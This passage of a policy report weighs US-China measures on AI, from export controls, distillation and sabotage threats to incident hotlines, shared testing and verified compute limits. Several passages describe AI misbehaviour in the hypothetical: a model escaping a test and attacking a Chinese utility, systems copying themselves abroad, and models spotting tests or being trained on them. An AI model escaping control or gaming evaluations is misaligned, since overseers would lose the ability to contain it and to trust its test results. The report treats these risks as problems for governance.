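Chinese companies have also obtained many chips they were not supposed to have. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At roughly $300,000 per eight-chip server, that would be about 67,000 chips. The think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

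In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) give a newer and much higher estimate, that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. The estimate comes from their own commercial model of the chip trade. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts with its server and cooling, so this could mean around a million of them. Chinese documents also suggest that the trade is large. *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents and found projects worth $3.2 billion built around restricted Nvidia processors, though that total includes buildings and unfinished plans.

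Smuggling on this scale helps explain how China kept up, so China's progress doesn't prove that tighter controls would fail. The smuggling also means that a new rule will do little without money for enforcement. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are asking whether officials mishandled one diversion investigation in Singapore.

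The controls still seem to cause a shortage. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, is running at 98 percent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. They would be unlikely to wait this long if smugglers could supply all the chips they wanted.

### Action against distillation

American developers can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts, checking customers' identities and hiding their models' detailed reasoning. These defences work better if competing developers warn each other, because a customer banned by one can move to the next. Anthropic also wants Congress to state clearly that distillation attacks are illegal. A House committee has unanimously approved a bill on the subject, and the White House has issued a memo.

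In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. This is a small amount of data compared with ordinary training sets. At 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) per exchange, it would come to 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2 percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used for V3. The effect could still be large, because good answers to hard problems improve a model far more per token than ordinary web text does. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train on OpenAI's outputs, although its web data contained some.

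Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because the American companies hold the account records and the Chinese companies hold the training data. Nobody has published a good measurement of how much a Chinese model's performance falls when its developer loses access. Until someone does, an adviser should treat action against distillation as a measure that takes few resources and has an unknown benefit.

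Restricting distillation does little harm to legitimate users only if the rules are narrow. Developers everywhere use distillation to make small models from their own large ones, and a loosely written ban could prohibit this. Strict identity checks would also keep out honest researchers and customers. Chip controls make copying more attractive by making chips scarce, but Anthropic points out that a laboratory still needs a minimum amount of compute to copy effectively.

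### Threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a harsher measure in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival use it to gain total dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, and could move on to open cyberattacks and eventually strikes on data centres. The expectation of such attacks should deter each side from trying for dominance.

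MAIM restrains the United States as well as China, so it is only partly a containment measure. To keep MAIM stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres away from cities, and let each other see enough to avoid attacking by mistake.

For the threat to work, a state has to notice a dangerous project in time, be able to stop it and convince the rival that it would try. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted all of this in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). The last steps towards superintelligence might look like ordinary work in a data centre, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Sabotage might also only delay a project. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the red lines would have to be clearer and come earlier, while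 there was still time to act.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has often worked without perfectly clear red lines. It has, but usually in cases involving acts that both sides could recognise afterwards. If Washington struck a data centre near Hangzhou because it had misread a training run, Beijing would see an unprovoked attack.

The best historical comparison for sabotaging China's data centres is the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and went on to install many more. A successful attack on China's data centres would probably delay it by months, at the risk of war with a country that, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Sabotage may be a threat whether or not anyone adopts it as policy, since the United States and China both have strong cyber forces.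 An adviser can reasonably plan for it, by protecting data centres and agreeing on what counts as an attack, without relying on sabotage to contain China.

### Retaliation and the cost to allies

China's most effective countermeasure is restricting mineral exports. It began requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements in April 2025 and announced much wider controls that October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The October controls also covered foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, much as American law covers foreign chips made with American technology.

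China's October controls came ten days after Washington extended its own restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The two governments then agreed that China would suspend its controls for a year and Washington would do the same with its rule, as recorded in BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). Beijing had forced the United States to suspend an export control in about a month. Any estimate of what a new control will achieve should therefore include the chance that Washington later trades it away.

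Beijing's response to the November 2026 rule has been angry but limited. The foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But a week later China extended a separate suspension of mineral restrictions on the United States, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). The suspension on rare earths ends on 10 January and the extended one on 27 January, so Beijing can retaliate before the American licence deadline in February.

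The November rule also costs other countries money. Bankers paused a $480 million loan for a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries in Southeast Asia. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. An American-owned data centre in Johor can avoid the new licence requirement for Malaysia, but a Malaysian-owned one there cannot. Governments that resent this may become more open to Huawei.

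The cost to Nvidia is smaller than its lobbying might suggest. Its licensed sales to China were about 2 percent of its reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. The cost would be larger if Nvidia could otherwise sell much more in China, but Beijing's limits on imports make that doubtful.

### When a delay of months is worth the cost

Even successful controls are likely to delay China by only months, so their value depends on what happens in those months. Anthropic's argument relies on its forecast that AI will be transformative by 2028. Someone who expects slower progress could accept all of Anthropic's figures and still reject its policy.

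| Forecast | What a six-month delay achieves | Is it worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over most AI research before about 2030, and the leader pulls away. | China reaches the turning point too late, and before its chip industry can catch up. | Yes, even at a high cost, if the leader can keep its AI under control. |
| AI improves steadily, with no turning point. | China gets each new ability six months later. | Only for narrow controls, mainly on military uses. |
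| Progress slows for a decade. | China catches up and gains a stronger chip industry along the way. | Probably not. |
| Whoever builds superintelligence first loses control of it. | Nothing, unless the leader spends the time on safety or an agreement. | Only with a plan for using the time. |

As a rough calculation, suppose an extra six months would be worth 100 if it decided the contest and nothing otherwise, and the harm from the controls is 10 on the same scale. The controls are worth having if the chance that they decide the contest is above 10 percent. Suppose an adviser sees a 60 percent chance of a turning point while the controls still work, and a 20 percent chance that six months would then be decisive. Multiplying these gives 12 percent, so the adviser should support the controls. If the chance of a turning point is 40 percent and the other estimate stays the same, the result is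 8 percent and the controls are not worth having.

Faster progress makes the same delay more valuable. If AI starts to improve twice as fast, a rival six months behind is missing what used to be a year's worth of improvements. The first and last rows of the table deserve serious weight now that laboratories in both countries are trying to automate their own research, though in 2022 it was reasonable to treat the first as speculation. The case is therefore strongest for controls on the most advanced chips, the tools to make them and large-scale remote access, and weak for broad restrictions on ordinary technology, which provoke similar retaliation and do little to slow the largest training runs.

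### Provocation, Taiwan and crisis channels

An adviser who looks at one measure at a time will miss the risks of containment as a whole. One is that containment brings about the race it is meant to win, as in the spiral model. China's chip programme is older than the controls, but Kok and colleagues report that the November rule is turning home-grown computing from a back-up plan into a priority. American pressure could also create a shortage that gives Beijing a reason to ration chips and direct them to a few favoured projects, which it has not done so far.

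Containment could also make a conflict over Taiwan more likely. When Chinese companies could buy freely from TSMC, a war that destroyed its factories would have cut off China's supply of advanced chips. The more Washington restricts those purchases, the less China would lose in such a war. The United States and its allies would lose far more, and if Beijing believed that those chips were about to give America permanent dominance, a blockade could look like a way to prevent it. There is no public evidence that Beijing reasons this way, and it would have many other reasons to avoid a war. But the risk grows with the size of the lead that containment is expected to produce, so officials who boast of a decisive advantage increase it. Building more chip factories outside Taiwan would reduce America's exposure, though it would take years.

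The last risk is that the two governments lose contact in a crisis. China cut several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks over weapons sales to Taiwan. None of these breaks was about chips, and contact has held up better recently. Trump met Xi the day after the remote-access rule took effect, and they still agreed to work on guardrails, so chip controls evidently do not have to end contact. An adviser should still ask, before each new measure, which channels Beijing might close in response and whether the timing could be less provocative.

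### Signs that a measure is failing

Supporters of containment can treat either a narrower or a wider gap as a reason for more controls, so officials should decide in advance what would count as failure.

| Measure | Sign of failure | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Chinese firms stop waiting for chips, and smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones. | Delivery times, resale prices and court cases |
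| Tool controls | China's output of advanced chips and memory rises quickly without new foreign machines. | Factory output and inspections of new chips |
| Remote-access limits | Chinese customers spread their work over many sites just below the threshold. | Data centres' customer records and electricity use |
| Action against distillation | Chinese models keep pace after their developers lose access to American ones. | Unpublished tests, before and after |
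| Threatened sabotage | The rival hides its projects or spreads them out and carries on. | Intelligence reports and construction sites |
| Containment as a whole | Washington repeatedly drops controls to get minerals, or Beijing stops answering calls. | Trade deals and the record of official contacts |

The total compute available to Chinese companies matters more than the share of China's chip market held by domestic chips. A rise in that share is, by itself, weak evidence that containment is failing, since it could happen simply because imports have fallen, leaving Chinese companies with less compute overall.

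Each sign also needs a number, a date and a consequence. For the remote-access rule, officials could decide now that if Chinese companies still get more than 20 percent of their compute from abroad without licences in December 2027, they will either pay for more inspections or drop the rule. They could also set a limit on the harm they will accept from the rule, such as three months without rare earth supplies. If Chinese compute falls as planned but the gap between the best American and Chinese models stays the same for a year, the rule will have worked as an export control but failed to extend the American lead.

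## How to choose and judge cooperative measures

A cooperative measure requires each government to tell its rival something, show it something or give something up. Two governments can exchange views while expecting the worst of each other, but neither will limit its own AI development unless it trusts the other or can catch it cheating. The table lists the options from least to most demanding.

| Measure | How it reduces danger | Precedent | How it fails |
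|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of views | Each side learns what the other fears and what it means by its terms. | Scientists' meetings in the Cold War | Delegates recite complaints and go home. |
| Incident channel | A quick warning keeps an accident from looking like an attack. | The 1963 hotline and the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement | The side at fault stays silent, or the other side doesn't believe it. |
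| Shared testing methods | Both sides find dangerous abilities before release. | American openness about nuclear weapon locks in 1962 | Fear of spying ends the contact. |
| Narrow prohibition | Both give up one dangerous use. | The 1963 test ban, and the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning | One side cheats in secret. |
| Verified limit on development | Neither side can pull ahead by racing. | The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles | Inspectors miss hidden sites, or nobody acts on a breach. |

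Exchanges of views and incident channels are confidence-building measures, modest steps that lower the chance of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's power. Governments can attempt harder agreements before these are finished. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement on 25 May 1972 and their first limits on long-range nuclear missiles the next day. Inspections take years to prepare, so an adviser who eventually wants a verified limit should start work on it while incident channels are still under discussion.

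### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Officials' talks in Geneva | No joint statement, and no second round |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | No AI session until September |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | A regular dialogue and an incident channel |
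| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Human involvement in major military decisions, by the American account |

The Geneva talks failed largely because the two delegations wanted to discuss different things. The Americans, led by Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic, wanted to discuss technical risks and China's misuse of AI. The Chinese team, led by Yang Tao, a diplomat responsible for relations with North America, objected to American technology restrictions. Chhabra had helped design those restrictions and was not there to negotiate them away. No second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025.

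The Lima statement of November 2024 was easier to agree on because neither the United States nor China wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It set no rules for the systems that warn leaders of an attack or recommend a response, and it gave neither government a way to verify the other's compliance.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the first of four meetings planned for the year, but AI talks started later. China's commerce ministry says the first session took place at trade negotiations just before the Washington summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the summit, the presidents made the dialogue regular. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House both described a dialogue on risks and benefits, another round in November and a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*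 (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. It says analysts saw no major breakthrough but valued the new working groups.

The governments still disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. When asked two days later whether talks with Washington were enough, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman repeated China's position that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

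Trump has been inconsistent about limits on AI. He agreed to the alert system in September despite his reluctance to add guardrails. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The next day Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". He may be willing to accept promises between two presidents but not international rules, which is roughly Kratsios's position. If so, a Chinese proposal for a joint limit has a better chance as a bilateral deal than as a UN one.

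### Did the November round take place?

According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

The meeting between Trump and Xi produced the promise to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), an account of Bessent's CNBC interview after the meeting, mentions no agreement on testing and no progress on the alert channel. In China's official account, Xinhua's Russian-language report of the meeting, Xi calls for closer contact to prevent AI risks and for AI to stay under human control, but only as a general appeal. The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for the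 whole relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

It is unclear whether officials held a separate AI session. Five days after the presidents met, Gilad Abiri (2026) still described the round as scheduled for November in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article for the Chinese outlet Caixin. Officials may have met quietly, postponed the round, or decided to count the summit as the round, and none of these would be a disaster. But an adviser shouldn't tell a minister that the dialogue has met twice, or that it has produced an exchange of testing methods, until one of the governments says so.

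### Unofficial dialogues and a world AI body

Because scientists cannot commit their governments to anything, they can discuss subjects that officials avoid. The Cold War model is the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both blocs starting in 1957. The most useful precedent is from 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Within months American scientists were working in a place their government had never managed to inspect, and they showed that monitoring there was practical.

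AI researchers have copied the format. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, met in Beijing in March 2024 and proposed red lines. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The Financial Times reported that scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic had also met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023. These meetings provide shared vocabulary and personal contacts, both of which would be hard to write a treaty without. They haven't visibly changed what companies build. Laboratories in both countries now openly pursue AI that helps to improve itself, so at least the red line on self-improvement needs a sharper definition or has already lost much of its force.

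Scientists do not always favour restraint. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading figure in the Soviet Academy of Sciences, helped persuade the Soviet leadership to modernise its biological weapons programme in the 1970s. A Chinese or American scientist at a dialogue may be sincere but not know what colleagues in a military laboratory are doing.

China's President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would help countries share technology, agree on standards and narrow the gap between rich and poor. Its headquarters would likely be in Shanghai. The UN General Assembly separately created a scientific panel on AI and an annual global dialogue in August 2025.

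A large body is a poor place to negotiate limits on a technology that two countries lead, because dozens of members would have to agree on rules that bind almost none of them. Washington would also see an organisation based in Shanghai with no American members as a Chinese sphere of influence. But a world body could circulate incident warnings and testing methods to countries that the bilateral channel leaves out. Washington could support that work through the UN without endorsing Beijing's organisation, though Kratsios's objection to "a globalist scheme of control" suggests that Washington would be reluctant.

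### Incident channels

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following June. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people have compared the new AI channel to this "red telephone". The hotline was a teleprinter rather than a telephone. Written messages gave translators time to work and left a record, and operators tested the line every hour so that both sides knew it was open.

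The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and American carriers sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was joining the war.

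Leaders can also lie over a hotline. When President Jimmy Carter used the Washington-Moscow hotline in December 1979 to protest the invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, although Soviet troops had just killed the Afghan president.

The Incidents at Sea agreement went further by setting rules for how crews behaved. American and Soviet ships had been shadowing and threatening each other for years, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required commanders not to simulate attacks on the other side's ships, to keep clear of its formations and to signal their intentions. Naval officers met every year to go through complaints. Serious incidents became less common, and the meetings continued through the breakdown in relations after 1979. The agreement worked because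 both navies wanted to avoid collisions, and because naval officers, not politicians, handled the complaints. It didn't settle political disputes, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a quarrel over the right of passage.

The 1998 maritime agreement between China and the United States was mostly a promise to consult and had few rules of conduct. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, American diplomats at first could not get senior Chinese officials to take their calls. The same thing happened during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. A channel to Beijing therefore needs a Chinese official on duty who has permission to answer.

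The AI channel so far resembles the 1998 agreement more than the 1972 one. Berkowitz reports that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements don't specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that Bessent has named runaway agents, AI systems acting outside their developers' control, as one subject for agreement.

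Some of the better suggestions come from China. *中美11月人工智能對話谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, sets out an agenda for the November round of US-China AI talks. The two sides would define a "major risk" and grade incidents by severity. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to include, and what should happen to a government that fails to report one. People close to the Chinese negotiating team told the account that there had been too little time for such details in September.

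Those details matter because the side at fault has a reason to keep quiet. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, Moscow made no announcement until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September. An AI system that has copied itself to a few servers abroad would be easier to hide than a radioactive cloud, because it leaves much less for a neighbour to detect.

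Suppose an American company's model escapes during a test and starts attacking computers at a Chinese electricity company. Without a warning, Beijing would take this for an American cyberattack. If the Americans send a warning within an hour and include the network addresses the model is using, Chinese engineers can block it and Beijing has a reason to wait before retaliating. Beijing might still suspect that Washington launched the attack and invented the accident. The Americans could respond by shutting down the servers the model is running on and handing over some of the logs. The agreement should therefore specify both when to send a warning and what help follows it.

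A company will usually know about an incident before its government does. The channel therefore depends on domestic rules that make developers report quickly, and voluntary pledges may not be enough. Yuyuan Tantian quotes California state senator Jerry McNerney suggesting that his state could act first while Washington moves slowly. California cannot run a hotline to Beijing, but it could require prompt reports from the companies based there.

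### Shared testing methods

Abiri points out that incident reports only help after something has gone wrong, and argues that the dialogue should move on to what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Shared testing methods are the least intrusive way to begin. If both governments worry that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, their experts can agree on whom to recruit for a trial, which tasks to set and how to score them. Each country can then test its own models without having to reveal their weights or its most sensitive questions.

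The Cold War precedent is a December 1962 speech in which John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, publicly described the electronic locks that the United States was adding to its nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use. He did so partly in the hope that Moscow would consider something similar. He explained the idea but kept the designs secret. An American government can do the same with AI safety methods. If it learns how to stop a model from escaping its test environment, it benefits when Chinese laboratories use the method too.

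Suspicion of spying can quickly end this kind of work. In the 1990s American and Chinese nuclear laboratories cooperated on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, and held a joint demonstration in Beijing in 1998. The programme collapsed the next year after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets. The work was useful, but it involved the same laboratories and some of the same people as weapons research. The problem is worse in AI safety, because a technique for finding a model's hidden abilities can also help a developer improve them.

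Agreed tests can mislead as well. Developers may train their models on the test, governments may report only good results, and models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Both countries could run the same test on the same open-weight model, which would help with the first two problems. Kimi K3 is an obvious candidate, since neither side would have to reveal anything. If American and Chinese testers got very different results, they would learn that their methods differed before either relied on the other's reports.

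### Narrow prohibitions

Rivals agree most readily to prohibit something neither wants, and the prohibition is easiest to keep when each can detect violations without the other's help. The 1963 test ban had the second advantage. It covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each government could detect from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests because the two governments could not agree on inspections.

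The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections and no such means of detection. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened it for signature in April 1972, and it came into force in 1975. It bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. The United States had already given up its weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union, one of the convention's three official guardians, expanded its programme through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and did some real pharmaceutical work.

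In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and many outside experts found this plausible. The cover-up held until people from inside the biological weapons programme talked. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, after the Soviet Union had breached the Biological Weapons Convention for as long as the treaty had existed.

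The Biological Weapons Convention failed partly because a weapons laboratory looks like a vaccine laboratory. It also did nothing to calm Soviet suspicion. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons program Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too. Inspections of American sites might have weakened that belief. Verification can therefore reassure the rival of a government that complies, as well as expose a government that cheats.

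Governments tried to add inspections in the 1990s. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. American officials are likely to raise the same two objections to inspecting data centres.

The Shenzhen promise on military AI is closer to the Biological Weapons Convention than to the test ban because it is hard to verify, since satellites cannot show whether a human approved a strike. Its scope is also vague, and an agreed text would have to define it. In his CNBC interview, Bessent applied the promise to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". The wider reading would require a human to approve each target that an AI system picks, while the narrower one would let a human approve a campaign and leave every target to the system.

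The promise is still worth having because officers in both countries who oppose handing decisions to machines can cite their president's word. The two governments could make it more useful by first applying it to a case that each could partly observe, such as keeping armed drones out of a stretch of the Taiwan Strait unless a human operator controls them and can answer a radio call.

### Verified limits and MIRI's draft agreement

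The best precedent for a verified limit is the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. For 13 years, American inspectors monitored the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors monitored a plant in Utah. The treaty broke down long after those inspections ended, and detecting the breach proved easier than correcting it. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, could not get it to comply and withdrew in 2019.

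In the 1980s, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed a secret weapons programme, some of it in the same complex as those sites. Inspectors therefore need the right to search places the host doesn't want them to see.

The most demanding proposal for AI cooperation comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until someone can show how to build it safely, but would let people keep using existing models.

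The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers must declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and accept monitoring. A separate limit of 10²³ covers further training of existing models. To enforce these limits, members would register every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and move them into monitored sites. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and check how the sites use them. Members would also ban research that makes superintelligence easier to build or violations harder to detect, protect whistleblowers and share intelligence. If a country continued the banned work, members could impose sanctions, then turn to sabotage and finally force.

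An H100 running at about 40 percent of its top speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Sixteen of them would need five years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster small enough to escape registration is not much of a threat. But the limit would also have outlawed DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each of 14.8 trillion tokens, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴. The largest runs since then have used over a hundred times the limit.

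Smuggled chips are a more serious problem. CNAS's middle estimate was that 140,000 reached China in 2024 alone. If inspectors missed 1 percent of those, the remaining 1,400 chips could complete an illegal run in about three weeks. Any government negotiating such an agreement would first need a credible count of the chips in both countries, and each year of uncontrolled sales and smuggling makes them harder to count. Someone who wants a treaty in 2030 therefore has a reason to support chip tracking now, even if they dislike export controls.

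Inspectors also have to learn what a data centre is doing without taking the owner's secrets. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in which each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would hand over a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small, randomly chosen parts of it on trusted machines to see whether the fingerprints matched. If they did, and the records accounted for all the chips' time, the chips would have had no time left for a hidden run.

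Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, makes this harder. Most of the computing is used to run the model, so from outside the training looks much like serving customers. No pair of rival governments has tried anything like Shavit's method, and securing it against a state that controls the building and the power supply would take years.

The research ban is the weakest part of the draft. Inspectors can count chips, but an idea that makes training ten times more efficient may come from a few people with a small cluster. If it leaks, the limit on operations would have to fall tenfold to have the same effect. Scher and colleagues concede that advances in methods could undermine the agreement and that the political will for it does not yet exist. Strong open-weight models add to the difficulty, because a secret project could start from one instead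 of training its own.

Opponents can fairly call MIRI's draft extreme. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is close or deadly will not accept a ban on most new models, a worldwide register of chips and the threat of force. But many of its measures would also work in a milder agreement. If the limit applied only to the few largest training runs, inspectors would have to watch dozens of data centres instead of thousands of smaller sites, though a cheat could do more without crossing the line. An adviser can ask which parts of MIRI's design a less drastic agreement would need. Almost any such agreement would need a chip register and a right to inspect undeclared sites.

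### The risks of cooperating, and the replies

Undetected cheating is the most serious danger, because the side that keeps its word may fall behind without knowing it. Detection needs to improve as AI progress speeds up, because a secret project can finish sooner and there is less time to find it. Suppose inspectors and spies have a 20 percent chance each month of finding such a project. If it takes six months, they have a 74 percent chance of finding it before it finishes. If it takes three, the chance falls to 49 percent.

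The usual reply is that detection need not be perfect if cheating brings little benefit. A government that complied could keep its own researchers and chips ready to resume work, which would limit what a rival could gain from a three-month lead won by cheating. This reply is much weaker if a short lead could become decisive.

Any cooperation beyond a simple exchange of views risks leaking secrets. The country with better models has more to lose, so Americans worry about this more than the Chinese do, although Beijing would be at least as nervous about foreigners inside its military sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial solution called managed access. Inspectors can demand entry, but the host may first cover equipment and log off computers if it answers their concerns another way. Agreements on testing can stick to methods, as McNaughton did with his locks. These precautions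 reduce the loss but don't remove it, so an adviser should ask the people who guard the secrets to estimate what an inspector could learn.

Another worry is that Beijing will use the talks to loosen export controls. This has some basis, because officials held the first AI session as part of a trade negotiation that also covered tariffs, minerals and chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes still open after Shenzhen.

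Washington has so far kept its export controls during the talks. It tightened them in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy. He also said that the military promise had "nothing to do with competition". The Palme Commission advised against linking arms talks to other disputes, and that advice applies here. A separate team of technical officials, with a written list of controls that are not negotiable, would protect the talks from the trade agenda. If a president later decides to trade chips for a verified limit, he should do so deliberately and know what he is getting.

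Cooperation can also create a false sense of safety. News of a hotline may persuade legislators that someone is dealing with the problem. Four days after the Washington summit, ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that analysts saw a shared risk but expected competition to hinder cooperation. Their caution is sensible, because most of the incidents that have alarmed governments this year began inside one company, and no agreement with Beijing would have prevented them.

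Supporters of talks can reply that the 1963 hotline made neither superpower careless, since both kept building satellites and radar to watch for an attack. Prohibitions are more dangerous in this respect because they can lead a government to stop looking. Officials should maintain or increase their intelligence effort on the rival's AI after an agreement.

### Signs of substance

The easiest test of any announcement is whether it requires someone to do something they would not have done anyway. Most 2026 promises do not pass it yet. The table applies the test to each measure.

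| Measure | Sign of substance | Sign of display | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Technical staff meet between summits and publish a list of tasks. | Talks happen only when the presidents need an announcement. | One session confirmed, in September. The November round is unclear. |
| Incident channel | Both sides publish triggers and deadlines, staff the line day and night, and test it. | Each side praises the channel and nobody can say how to use it. | Agreed, with no public triggers or staff. |
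| Shared testing | Both run the same test on one model and compare results. | Delegations exchange presentations. | Bessent expected an exchange. No result is public. |
| Military promise | One agreed text defines a major action. | Each capital describes the promise in its own words. | Separate accounts only. |
| Limits on development | Inspectors visit a site, or a developer changes its plans. | Both sides renounce something that neither intended to build. | Nothing agreed. |
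| All of them | Contact continues through a crisis over chips or Taiwan. | One side suspends the talks to show anger. | Survived new chip controls. No Taiwan crisis has tested it. |

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Another promise to keep humans in control would require no concession from either government. A published list of incidents that each side must report would be a small result, but each government would first have to decide what it is willing to admit to the other.

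## How to combine the two approaches and test the result

Most governments will want both kinds of measure, such as chip controls and an incident channel. They have to decide which to take first, whether one should depend on another, and how they would know if the combination was failing.

### Three orders of action

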